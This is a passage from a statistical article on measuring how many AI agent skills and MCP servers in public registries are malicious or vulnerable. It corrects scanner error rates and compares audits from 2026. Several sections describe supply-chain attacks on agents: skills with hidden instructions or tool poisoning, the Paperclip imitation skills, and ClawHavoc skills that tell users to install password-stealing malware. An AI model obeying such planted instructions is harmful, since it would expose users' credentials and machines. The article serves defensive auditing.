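flag rate = recall × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)

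Solving for *π* gives:

*π* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for errors in medical tests. In the invented registry of 1,000 extensions, the detector had 80% recall and 90% specificity, and it flagged 13.5% of the extensions. The formula gives 0.035 / 0.7, or 5%, which is the true prevalence.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when recall equals 1 − specificity, because the detector then flags good and bad extensions at the same rate. One of the package scanners that Vu and colleagues tested came close to this, flagging 66.7% of malicious packages and 70.2% of random ones.

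SkillScan caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills in its validation sample and left 129 of the 137 harmless ones unflagged. It flagged 26.1% of the whole collection, so the corrected prevalence is:

(0.2610 + 0.9416 − 1) / (0.8254 + 0.9416 − 1) = 0.2026 / 0.7670 = 26.4%

Liu, Wang and colleagues made the same correction but rounded the specificity first, which gave 26.5%. The correction changes little because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The scanner missed vulnerable skills equal to about 4.6% of the collection and wrongly flagged harmless skills equal to about 4.3% of it.

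The formula assumes that the sample gives unbiased values for recall and specificity. But the team deliberately oversampled flagged skills, which raises the measured recall and lowers the measured specificity. It does not bias precision or the share of unflagged skills that are vulnerable, so an auditor can use those instead. Reviewers found 52 of 60 flagged skills and 11 of 140 unflagged skills vulnerable:

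0.261 × 86.7% + 0.739 × 7.9% = 28.4%

This is probably the better estimate. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried to correct for the oversampling, but they chose weights that made vulnerable skills 26.1% of the sample, which assumes that the flag rate is the true prevalence. They also report that recall rose from 82.5% to 83.8% after weighting, but their weights cannot change recall because every vulnerable skill gets the same weight.

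### How wide the margin should be

For a share *p* measured on *n* skills, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margins that Liu, Wang and colleagues published fit this formula when *n* is 200, the size of the whole sample. But precision depends only on the 60 flagged skills, and recall only on the 63 vulnerable ones.

| Measure | Estimate | Published margin | Relevant skills | Margin with that number |
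|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.7% | ±4.7 points | 60 | ±8.6 points |
| Recall | 82.5% | ±5.3 points | 63 | ±9.4 points |

The same mistake probably affects the published prevalence range of 23.1% to 30.2%. At SkillScan's values, a one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 0.96 points, and a one-point error in recall moves it by about 0.34. Combining the two uncertainties, using the correct numbers of skills, gives a range of about 21% to 31%, or about 24% to 32% for the alternative estimate of 28.4%.

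Both ranges assume that the reviewers' labels are correct. They also leave out the language model's inconsistency between runs, which the team estimated could move the result by up to another 1.4 points.

Many published methods would also make the range too narrow because they treat recall and specificity as known exactly. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* compared four ways of calculating the range, three of which make this assumption. Rogan and Gladen's own method allows for uncertainty in both, but it relies on an approximation that performs poorly.

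The difference is largest when the property is rare. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) reanalysed a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, where 1.5% of people tested positive. Ignoring the test's errors gives a prevalence range of 1.1% to 2.0%, and allowing for them with a standard approximation widens it to 0.2% to 3.5%.

Groups of related extensions widen the range further. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a comparable problem when it used a language model to judge whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. To estimate the margin of error, the study repeatedly drew whole papers at random, with all their pairs, and recalculated the result each time. Auditors of skills could do the same with whole publishers, so that one attacker's 80 near-identical skills would enter or leave the sample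 together.

### Why the correction fails for rare malware

Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of the 98,380 skills they collected as malicious. If SkillScan's error rates applied to a property this rare, scanning those skills would produce about 130 correct flags and 5,740 false alarms. The detector would flag 6.0% of the skills, and only 2.2% of its flags would be correct.

If the specificity were known exactly, the formula would convert that 6.0% back into 0.16%. But the team measured specificity on only 137 harmless skills, so it is uncertain by about 3.9 points either way. The prevalence estimate would therefore be 0.16%, plus or minus about 5 points. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would require about 358,000 labelled harmless skills, more than three times the size of the collection.

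The formula can also give a negative estimate. If the same detector flagged 4% of a registry, less than its false alarm rate of 5.8%, the corrected prevalence would be −2.4%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls such values meaningless, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces them with zero. An auditor who reports zero should still give the upper end of the range, which in this case is nearly 3%.

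Error rates can also differ between collections. Four of SkillScan's eight false alarms in the sample were legitimate security tools, so its specificity would probably be lower in a registry with more of them. If specificity fell by two percentage points, the flag rate would rise by about two points even with the same amount of malware, and that rise is about 12 times the 0.16% the auditor is trying to measure.

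### Sampling flagged and unflagged extensions separately

The separate samples of flagged and unflagged extensions that auditors use to check a detector can also give the prevalence directly, with no need to know recall and specificity in advance. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, because the detector scans every extension first and people read the samples second. The estimate is:

prevalence = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

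The miss rate is the share of unflagged extensions that have the property. This calculation gave 28.4% for SkillScan. Etteib and colleagues read only flagged skills, so they could estimate only the first term of the sum.

Suppose a detector flags 600 of a registry's 10,000 extensions. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged extensions and find 10 malicious, then read 400 of the unflagged ones and find none. The estimated prevalence is 6% × 5% = 0.3%, or 30 extensions. If the reviewers had read 600 extensions chosen at random from the whole registry, they would probably have found about two malicious ones, too few for a useful estimate.

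Auditors can divide skills into more than two groups for sampling. SkillScan set aside 1,203 skills as uncertain, and reviewers judged 44% of a sample of these vulnerable, which suggests about 530 in total. Of 140 unflagged skills, 11 were vulnerable, which suggests that the scan missed about 1,800 vulnerable skills overall. The uncertain skills made up 5% of the unflagged group but about 29% of the misses, so sampling them separately would make the estimate more precise.

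For a fixed total number of readings, the estimate is most precise when the number read from each group is proportional to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is a guess at the share of it that has the property. With SkillScan's figures and 200 readings, the formula gives about 65 flagged skills, 14 uncertain ones and 121 others. The team read 60 flagged and 140 unflagged skills, which is close to this split.

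Weighting can change the result. Liu, Wang and colleagues also studied 1,218 skills by category and found 38.7% vulnerable. Skills with scripts made up 40% of that sample but 11.5% of the collection. Weighting for this and for the two registries' sizes lowered the rate to 27.3%. The team had also oversampled rare kinds of vulnerability, and these weights did not correct for that.

### When a sample contains no bad extensions

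If a share *p* of extensions is malicious, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Auditors who find no malicious extensions in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In the invented registry of 10,000, the 400 clean extensions are consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.75%. That rate would mean about 70 missed malicious extensions, more than twice the 30 in the estimate.

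The rule of three is slightly too cautious for small samples. For the 18 benign repositories in the review by Holzbauer and colleagues, it gives an upper limit of 3/18, or 17%. The exact limit is 15%, because if 15% of repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain no malicious ones about 5% of the time (0.85^18). If the two repositories that had disappeared before the review were both malicious, the limit would be about 30%.

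A scan that flags nothing is weaker evidence than a review that finds nothing, because detectors miss some malicious skills. Etteib and colleagues scanned 2,512 skills from Skills.sh and flagged none. If these were a random sample, the rule of three would put the flag rate below 0.12%. But their detector caught only 11 of 21 malicious skills in a laboratory test. If its recall was the same on Skills.sh, up to about 0.23% of the skills there could be malicious.

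### A range for the 157 confirmed skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If those labels are right, at least 0.16% of the skills were malicious. Any others would be among the 4,130 candidates that the team did not confirm or the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

The team's review of 413 unconfirmed candidates suggests about 80 missed attacks in all, but with a sample of this size the true number could be from about 40 to 160. The team did not determine whether the much larger group of skills with dormant triggers was malicious.

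The skills that matched no pattern leave even more room for error. The 150 harmless examples in the team's accuracy test were a random sample of these skills. The two researchers replaced 12 they disagreed about, so they examined about 162. Even if all 162 were harmless, by the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 1,700 malicious skills. If all 12 disputed skills were malicious, the estimate for the whole group would be about 7,000.

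| What counts as malicious | Skills | Share of 98,380 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed skills only | 157 | 0.16% |
| Confirmed skills and estimated missed attacks | 237 | 0.24% |
| The same, plus 1.9% of skills that matched no pattern | About 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Confirmed skills, missed attacks and every dormant trigger | About 4,100 | 4.2% |

The last two rows are limits, not likely values. Auditors could narrow the range by reading more of the skills that matched no pattern. If they read about 1,800 and found none malicious, the limit for that group would fall to about 157 skills. Reading that many at 15 minutes each would take one person 450 hours.

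Other confirmed counts are minimums for the same reason. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), by the security company Snyk, reports 76 confirmed malicious skills, mostly from an archived copy of ClawHub. The researchers did not have time to review every flag, so they warn that 76 is not the total. They also separately counted copies published under new names or authors, so the number of distinct attacks could be lower.

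### What the 0.52% refers to

Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 doubly flagged pairs and found 15 suspicious, or 0.52%. At the same rate, all 8,153 doubly flagged pairs would include about 42 suspicious ones, with a margin of error from about 26 to 70. The abstract gives the 0.52% soon after the total of 238,180 skills, so a reader could easily multiply the two and wrongly conclude that about 1,240 skills were suspicious.

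Dividing 42 by 238,180 gives 0.02%, but this is not the prevalence of malware either, because it counts every skill flagged by only one scanner or neither as safe. The human review adds little certainty, since an upper limit of 15% would allow about 430 malicious pairs among the 2,887 instead of 15.

### Why capture–recapture fails here

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals they cannot see. They might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the lake probably has about 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 fish.

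The capture-recapture formula also seems to apply to two scanners. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 of 67,453 skills, a static analyser flagged 4,434, and 586 skills were flagged by both. The formula gives an estimate of 5,225 × 4,434 / 586, or about 39,500 bad skills, which is 59% of the registry. The other pairs of scanners give even higher estimates.

| Scanners | Shared flags | Implied bad skills | Share of registry |
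|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 39,500 | 59% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 41,500 | 62% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 52,200 | 77% |

These results are not believable because capture–recapture assumes that every flagged skill is malicious, and many are harmless. If two scanners flagged skills at random, the formula would on average give roughly the size of the whole registry. VirusTotal and static analysis would share about 343 flags by chance, so their actual overlap of 586 is not far from random.

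False alarms can greatly inflate the estimate even when both scanners are fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and each scanner independently catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Each scanner flags 575 skills, and about 89 are flagged by both. The formula then gives about 3,700 malicious skills instead of 100. If reviewers first removed the false alarms, each scanner would have 80 correct flags, 64 of them shared, and the formula would give 100.

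Even with confirmed flags, the method requires the scanners to find malicious skills independently. Scanners that specialise in different attacks, as VirusTotal and SkillSpector do, flag few of the same skills, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate is too low if both scanners catch the same easy cases. If they both caught 40 obvious attacks and missed 60 hidden ones, the formula would give 40 instead of 100.

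### A worked example from the official MCP Registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) audited the official MCP Registry in August 2026 and published more of the numbers needed for a correction than most audits do. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the registry and scanned it for 31 patterns in eight classes, such as accepting network connections without a login.

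The scanner flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%) for at least one problem and 1,599 (11.14%) for at least one high-severity problem. These flags are signs of risk in the code, not demonstrated attacks.

To measure the scanner's errors, Kraishan labelled 414 items by hand. These were 294 flagged findings (42 from each of the seven classes that had any) and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Cases that were impossible to decide counted as false alarms. Kraishan did all the labelling alone, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

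Of the 294 sampled findings, 165 were correct, a pooled precision of 56%. The sample weights every class equally, but some classes are far more common than others. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged raises precision to about 68%. Kraishan therefore corrected each class separately, multiplying its flag rate by its own precision.

| Problem | Servers flagged | Flag rate | Correct findings | Corrected rate |
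|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the network without protection | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked requests to other addresses | 191 | 1.33% | 30 of 42 | 0.95% |
| Possible injection of commands | 152 | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad access | 127 | 0.88% | 10 of 42 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of passwords or keys | 99 | 0.69% | 16 of 42 | 0.26% |
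| Passing on a caller's access token | 98 | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |

The correction cuts the command injection rate to a sixth of the flag rate but hardly changes the dependency rate. Precision was low when a flag's correctness depended on how the program later used a value, which pattern matching cannot track.

The corrected rates for network exposure, command injection and token passing, the high-severity classes with findings, add up to about 7.6%, compared with 11.14% uncorrected. Adding them is reasonable because few servers had more than one of these problems. Using the pooled precision instead would have given 6.2%. Kraishan gives no margin of error for the 7.6%, but the sizes of the labelled samples imply a range of about 6.2% to 8.9%.

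One reason the true rate could be higher is that Kraishan measured precision per finding but reports prevalence per server. The scanner raised 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers, so many of the servers had more than one. If a server has two findings, each with an independent 71% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 92%.

The second reason is that the correction removes false alarms but does not add missed problems. Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7%. Kraishan treats this as small, but it is a rate per file, and the repositories averaged 19 files each. If misses were spread evenly, a server with 19 files would have a 27% chance of at least one missed problem. Misses are probably more concentrated, but the sample does not show by how much.

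The reported recall of at least 94% in every class has the same weakness. Both missed problems involved passing on access tokens, a class in which the scanner found 33 of 35 known cases, or 94%. But the 120 files represent more than 240,000 unflagged ones. If they were a random sample, about 4,000 unflagged files would contain a missed problem of this kind, while the scanner correctly flagged only about 77 servers for it. Recall could therefore be far below 94%. Kraishan acknowledges that the labels cannot establish recall for the whole population. Labelling whole servers instead of single files would have given a miss rate in the same unit as the prevalence figure.

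The eighth class was tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. The scanner found none in 14,353 servers, and Kraishan gives an upper limit of 0.027%. This is a limit on how often the scanner would flag such an attack, not on how often the attack occurs, because the labelled sample contained no examples with which to measure recall. Kraishan notes that disguised instructions would escape the scanner's patterns.

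All these rates leave out the 7,290 servers whose code Kraishan did not obtain. The corrected rate for the whole registry would be 5.0% if none of those servers had a high-severity problem and 38.7% if all of them did.

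## Measuring user exposure and change over time

Even a well-corrected prevalence figure counts every catalogue entry equally, whether one person or a hundred thousand installed it, and it describes only a single date. To judge how many users are in danger, an auditor needs to know how often people install the bad extensions and how long they stay available.

### The share of installs

Install-weighted prevalence is the share of all installs in a stated period that went to extensions with the property being counted. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills with a million installs between them, and 100 skills (1%) are malicious. The last column below gives the chance that a user who makes ten installs gets at least one malicious skill, assuming each install is an independent random draw.

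| Average installs per malicious skill | Installs of malicious skills | Install-weighted prevalence | Chance in ten installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 89% |

The 20% case is near the upper limit for a real registry. *After the Party* found that the most popular 1% of ClawHub's skills had 21.4% of its downloads in June 2026, so malware could reach 20% of downloads only if it made up almost all of that top 1%.

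Audits often don't measure how many users install each extension. Snyk (2026) told readers in February that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That would be true only if people installed flawed skills as often as other skills.

Security problems can be more or less prevalent among popular extensions than among others. On ClawHub, Pandey and colleagues found threats less often in the most downloaded band than in the least downloaded one. In the official MCP Registry, Kraishan flagged 7.5% of the servers in the most-starred tenth for a high-severity problem, compared with 11.1% overall. But in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) confirmed accidental flaws in 381 of 48,682 ClawHub skills, and popular skills were overrepresented, with 13.6% of the affected skills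 ranking in the top tenth by downloads.

Six months later, those skills had 529,181 downloads. ClawHub's total had already reached 62.3 million in June, so the skills accounted for at most about 0.85% of downloads, compared with 0.78% of the catalogue in March. In this case, the catalogue share roughly matches the upper limit on exposure.

### What install counters count

Download counts usually include automated downloads. *SpellBound* (2020) noted that npm and PyPI count downloads by mirrors and by bots that fetch every package for analysis. ClawHub's counts may also include automated downloads. The less popular half of its skills averaged about 360 downloads each in June, although most skills on the registry had no stars or comments.

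Automated downloads move install-weighted prevalence towards the catalogue share, because bots tend to download every skill equally. If bots downloaded each of the 10,000 skills in the example 350 times, the 0.01% would appear to be 0.8%, and the 20% would appear to be 5.2%.

Attackers can also inflate download counts. Swierzy et al. (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, found no indication that npm limits how often it counts repeated downloads from the same address. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, used a script to raise the median download count of randomly chosen Python packages from about 20 to 100. Three months later, they detected no effect on real downloads. A larger boost might have had an effect, but their result suggests that a faked count can make exposure look much greater without attracting many victims.

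Install counters, by contrast, tend to undercount. Skills.sh relies on usage reports from its own tool, so it misses people who copy the files by hand. *After the Party* excluded ClawHub's install counts because they were too low, while Li and colleagues considered them cleaner than download counts. Both can be right, since a counter can exclude most bots and still miss many people. If it misses the same share of installs for every skill, the percentage of affected users stays correct and only their number is too low.

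Cloning splits a skill's installs across many entries. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% had at least one close match. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. If 40 accounts each publish a copy of one malicious skill and each copy gets 50 installs, every copy looks obscure, but together they have 2,000 installs. Auditors should add up installs for each group of matching skills as well as for each entry.

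### The skill family with 1.7 million installs

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads. The figure came from Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, which describes it as the sum of the install counts Skills.sh displayed for the whole family. Zenity Labs warns that this total is not a count of unique users, and TechRadar repeats the warning below its headline.

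The skills imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. They appeared on Skills.sh on 5 July as clean copies, and the attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July. That day, the registry's 24-hour trending list showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six listed. The six counts were therefore almost equal, which suggests that most installers took the whole set. By August, several of the skills had install counts near 300,000. If each installer took all six, the 1.7 million installs represent about 280,000 installations of the set.

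The number of victims is probably lower still. Some people installed the skills before 11 July and may never have updated them. Automated systems can install the same skill repeatedly, and the attacker could have inflated the counters. In addition, the harmful command was in a secondary file that the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip itself. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack harmed.

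Even so, this attack would have been almost invisible in a catalogue percentage, because six entries would be less than 0.01% of the 79,735 skills that Skills.sh listed in March. Zenity (2026) publicised its research while launching a skill-scanning service, which gave it a reason to emphasise the largest number, but it was careful in describing what that number means.

### Snapshots and survival curves

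A snapshot shows what a registry lists at one moment, so it tends to miss malware that the registry removes quickly, as in the Chrome Web Store audits. Repeated crawls catch more of this malware and show roughly when each extension disappeared. Weekly crawls, for example, show the week in which an extension was removed.

Time to removal also depends on which event it is measured from. The Paperclip imitations stayed up for 28 days after they were first listed and 22 days after they turned malicious, but less than 12 hours after Zenity Labs reported them. The same attacker's two PyPI packages were up for less than two hours before somebody identified them as malicious.

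A survival curve shows what share of extensions is still listed after each length of time. Calculating it takes some care, because an audit ends before every extension has disappeared. Suppose auditors follow 100 malicious skills from the day of publication, and the registry removes 20 in their first week. Of the 80 that remain, 30 are so new that the audit ends before their second week. The registry removes 10 of the other 50 in their second week. The two-week survival rate is:

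80/100 × 40/50 = 64%

Dividing the 70 skills still listed by 100 would give 70%, but this wrongly assumes that all 30 new skills will survive their second week. The correct method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It still leaves out skills that the registry removed before the auditors first saw them. Liu, Wang and colleagues said this gap could be measured only by tracking removals over time.

No public study gives a full survival curve for malicious skills, but the counts in *After the Party* show how quickly skills of all kinds disappear from ClawHub. At least 2,368 of the 33,399 skills listed on 20 March (7%) were gone by 22 June. In the next 22 days, the registry lost 1.5% of the skills created by 20 March and 3.3% of the newer ones. These figures include skills that their owners withdrew.

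Among the skills created by 20 March, those that disappeared between June and July tended to have more downloads than those that stayed. The registry may have checked popular skills first, or malicious skills may have had inflated download counts. Either way, the skills that disappeared would make up a larger share of downloads than of entries.

A server's absence from a registry can also be temporary. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP Registry over 89 days. Although 885 servers went missing at least once, only 133 were missing at the end. Most returned unchanged, which suggests brief technical faults. An auditor who treated every absence as a removal would have overstated removals more than sixfold.

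### When the catalogue grows faster than the audit

A registry can grow so quickly that a percentage is out of date before anyone publishes it. On skillsmp.com, the count rose from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 in the crawl a month later, so at least 79% of the skills in the later crawl were not in the first.

Suppose 150 of the December skills were malicious, and nobody added or removed malicious skills over the next month. The malicious share would fall from 1.0% to 0.2%, although users could still install the same 150. Attackers would have had to add about 580 more to keep the share at 1.0%. A falling percentage therefore does not show that a registry has become better at removing malware.

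In early 2026, the security company Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub rose from 341 to 824 as the registry grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700. The malicious share fell from 11.9% to at most 7.7%, but the second share is hard to interpret because Koi's count of 824 may include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

ClawHub then nearly doubled between March and June, from 33,399 skills to 65,175. *After the Party* found that 63% of the skills listed in June dated from March and April. Growth slowed after that, and the registry had 68,096 skills in mid-July.

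Public review did not keep up. In June, almost every skill named its owner and showed at least one automated review status, but only 1.7% had a comment, and 78% had neither a comment nor a star. The lack of comments does not prove that nobody examined the skills, since most people who read a skill never comment on it. Among the readable skills, 85% contained text suggesting a privileged capability, such as running commands or using the network. That share probably overstates how many skills had such capabilities, because the detector counted evidence as weak as a web address.

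During the study, ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline and the registry stopped providing the text of comments, so outside auditors lost access to some of the evidence.

### Servers that change under the same name

An extension can change substantially while it stays listed. Kraishan measured this in the official MCP Registry by comparing consecutive version records for 8,900 servers with more than one version. The comparison checked each server's description, software packages and the addresses of any remote servers.

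| Change between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Any silent change | 3,612 | 40.6% |
| Description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. Most of the servers with silent changes had a new description, which could be as harmless as a corrected spelling mistake. The 370 that moved to a different host matter more, because a user's requests could start going to a different operator without warning. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

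The percentages leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers, 21% changed and 1.7% moved to a different host. In Bharti's snapshots, a similar share of servers (25%) changed at least once in 89 days, although that figure includes changes to any field.

Kraishan also found that half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, and concluded that a typical user's review is out of date the same day. That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation leaves out servers that never changed, and many first-day edits probably happened before anyone had installed the server.

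Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity flag. This may reflect careless development, as Kraishan suggests, but the comparison did not adjust for code size, which was strongly associated with flags.

Extrapolating from daily change rates can also overstate how many servers change over time. Bharti found that about 1.5% of servers changed on a typical day, but only 12% changed within a month, because the same servers kept changing. If a different set had changed each day, the monthly figure would have been 36%. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

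When Bharti simulated rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes, the rechecks caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and could not cover newly added servers. A better approach is to store a hash of the scanned text and scan again whenever the hash changes. For descriptions, this would have meant about 39 new scans a day.

Neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves, because the registry does not record them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive releases of MCP servers and found that developers had later modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. The share of remote servers that still worked also fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

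Testing a server's behaviour repeatedly can reveal changes that don't appear in the registry, but it also produces false alarms. In *ProbeID* (2026), 4 of 59 tools behaved differently after 24 hours, but three of those belonged to a weather server whose answers were supposed to change.

A web page that an extension refers to can also change while the extension's own files stay the same. Anthropic warns about this in its documentation, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. A clean scan therefore applies only to the files and linked content the scanner examined, as they were at the time.

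### Reports, removals and returns

Who auditors should notify depends on what they find. Zenity Labs reported the Paperclip imitations to Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Both removed the reported material within 12 hours. But removing a listing does not delete the copies on users' machines, and Zenity Labs warned that other repositories might also have copied the instructions. Kraishan found what appeared to be working passwords and keys in public code and reported them to the hosting platform and to the companies that issued them, which could cancel them.

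Accidental flaws are harder to deal with because usually only the skill's author can fix them. Li and colleagues reported their confirmed vulnerabilities to ClawHub's operators. Six months after the original snapshot, 83% of the 381 affected skills were still listed, compared with 82% of a larger group with outdated dependencies, most of which an attacker could not exploit through the agent. The similar rates suggest that ClawHub did not remove the confirmed cases more readily than others, although Li and colleagues do not say when they reported them.

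Skill authors had fixed little in the meantime. In the larger group, 88.7% of the known dependency problems remained, and authors had upgraded or removed the faulty dependency in only 1.7% of cases. Abandonment does not explain the lack of fixes, since 55% of the skills had a new version.

Malicious skills often return under another name. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake management tool called clawhub that the registry removed on 3 February 2026. A variant called clawdhub1 was still active when Snyk wrote and had nearly 100 installs. An auditor who tracks skills only by name would record a removal and a separate new malicious skill. Grouping the two by their content would show that the attack had continued.

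Early reports also led ClawHub to add VirusTotal screening. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that ClawHub had removed or marked the early malicious skills, but that the attackers' servers were still active more than three months later and new skills kept arriving.

When a registry removes the malicious skills an audit finds, the next audit measures a different population. Suppose a registry has 100 malicious skills, a detector finds 80, and the registry removes them. Attackers then publish 50 new ones, of which the same detector finds 40. It still misses the 20 left over from the first audit, so it now finds 40 of 70. Its recall has fallen from 80% to 57%, even though neither the detector nor the attackers' methods have changed. An auditor who corrected the second count using the original 80% would estimate 50 malicious skills instead of 70.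 Auditors who repeat a study therefore need to measure recall again, using a fresh sample of unflagged skills.

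## Comparing the 2026 audits of agent skills

In 2026, published estimates of the share of bad agent skills ranged from 0.16% to 46.8%. The audits counted different properties in different registries, and ClawHub alone grew more than twentyfold during the months when they were done.

*ClawdPwned*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, identified 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills as likely malicious. VirusTotal classified 6,637 of 35,878 skills submitted to it as malicious, according to its report *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). ClawHub itself labeled 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, according to verdicts published in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

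| Audit | Date of data | Source of skills | Examined | Property counted | Confirmation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues (SkillScan) | December 2025 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 31,132 | Vulnerable for any reason | Hand labels for a sample | 26.1% |
| Koi | About 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | Malicious | A researcher validated every case | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | Early February 2026 | ClawHub, top 100 on Skills.sh | 3,984 | Malicious | People reviewed some of the flags | 76 (1.9%) |
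| Snyk | Early February 2026 | The same | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | None for most flags | 534 (13.4%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | ClawHub | 2,556 | Likely malicious | None described | 49 (1.9%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Early 2026 | Two registries | 98,380 | Malicious | Sandbox run and two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | ClawHub | Up to 16,755 | Flagged by the registry's scanners | None | 46.8% |
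| Wang and colleagues (MalSkills) | 2026 | Seven registries | 150,108 | Malicious | Two reviewers, a third to decide | 400 (0.27%) |
| Koc and colleagues | End of May 2026 | ClawHub | 67,453 | Malicious verdict from the registry | A language model wrote almost all verdicts | 206 (0.31%) |
| VirusTotal | Up to October 2026 | Files submitted to VirusTotal | 35,878 | Malicious | None described | 6,637 (18.5%) |

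### How Koi and Snyk did their audits

Koi used an AI agent to help examine every skill on ClawHub around the start of February. The researcher Oren Yomtov validated all 341 skills that Koi called malicious. Koi does not describe validating the other 2,516, so its count is best read as a well-supported minimum.

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarizers, but their instructions listed a "prerequisite" that was malware. Windows users had to download a ZIP file protected with a password, which keeps virus scanners from checking its contents. Mac users had to paste in a command that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Many skills were near-copies with random endings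 to their names, such as solana-07bcb and solana-1fuhx.

The other six skills worked differently. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market and a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. One posed as a weather tool and stole the agent's configuration file. The remaining three offered a fake login tool, and its Mac version came from the same server address as the ClawHavoc malware. If the same attacker published those three, that attacker was responsible for 338 of the 341 skills.

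Snyk scanned a copy of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, using scanners that combined fixed rules with language models. Three of the scanners looked for problems that Snyk rated critical: prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Human reviewers then confirmed that 76 of the flagged skills were malicious.

The headline of Snyk's February post reported prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, but neither number matches the findings in the post. Snyk found 1,467 skills (36.8%) with at least one security issue of any kind, including mild ones such as reading outside web pages. Its scanner flagged prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

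The figure for passwords or keys written into skills also changed later. In February Snyk reported them in 10.9% of ClawHub skills. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later account of the same audit by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, put the rate at 0.7%. The paper does not explain the change, but the first figure looks like a copying mistake because it is identical to the rate Snyk gave for suspicious downloads.

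Snyk also reported that its critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the top 100 on Skills.sh. The detection rate is partly circular, because reviewers found those malicious skills among the ones Snyk's scanners had flagged. Finding no false alarms in 100 skills is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 120 of the 3,984 skills, even if ordinary skills are as easy to classify as popular ones.

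*ClawdPwned* judged skills against a list of ten major risks in language-model applications, compiled by the security nonprofit OWASP. One of its "likely malicious" examples collects credit card details and makes purchases on its own, which could be theft or the behavior of a recklessly designed shopping tool.

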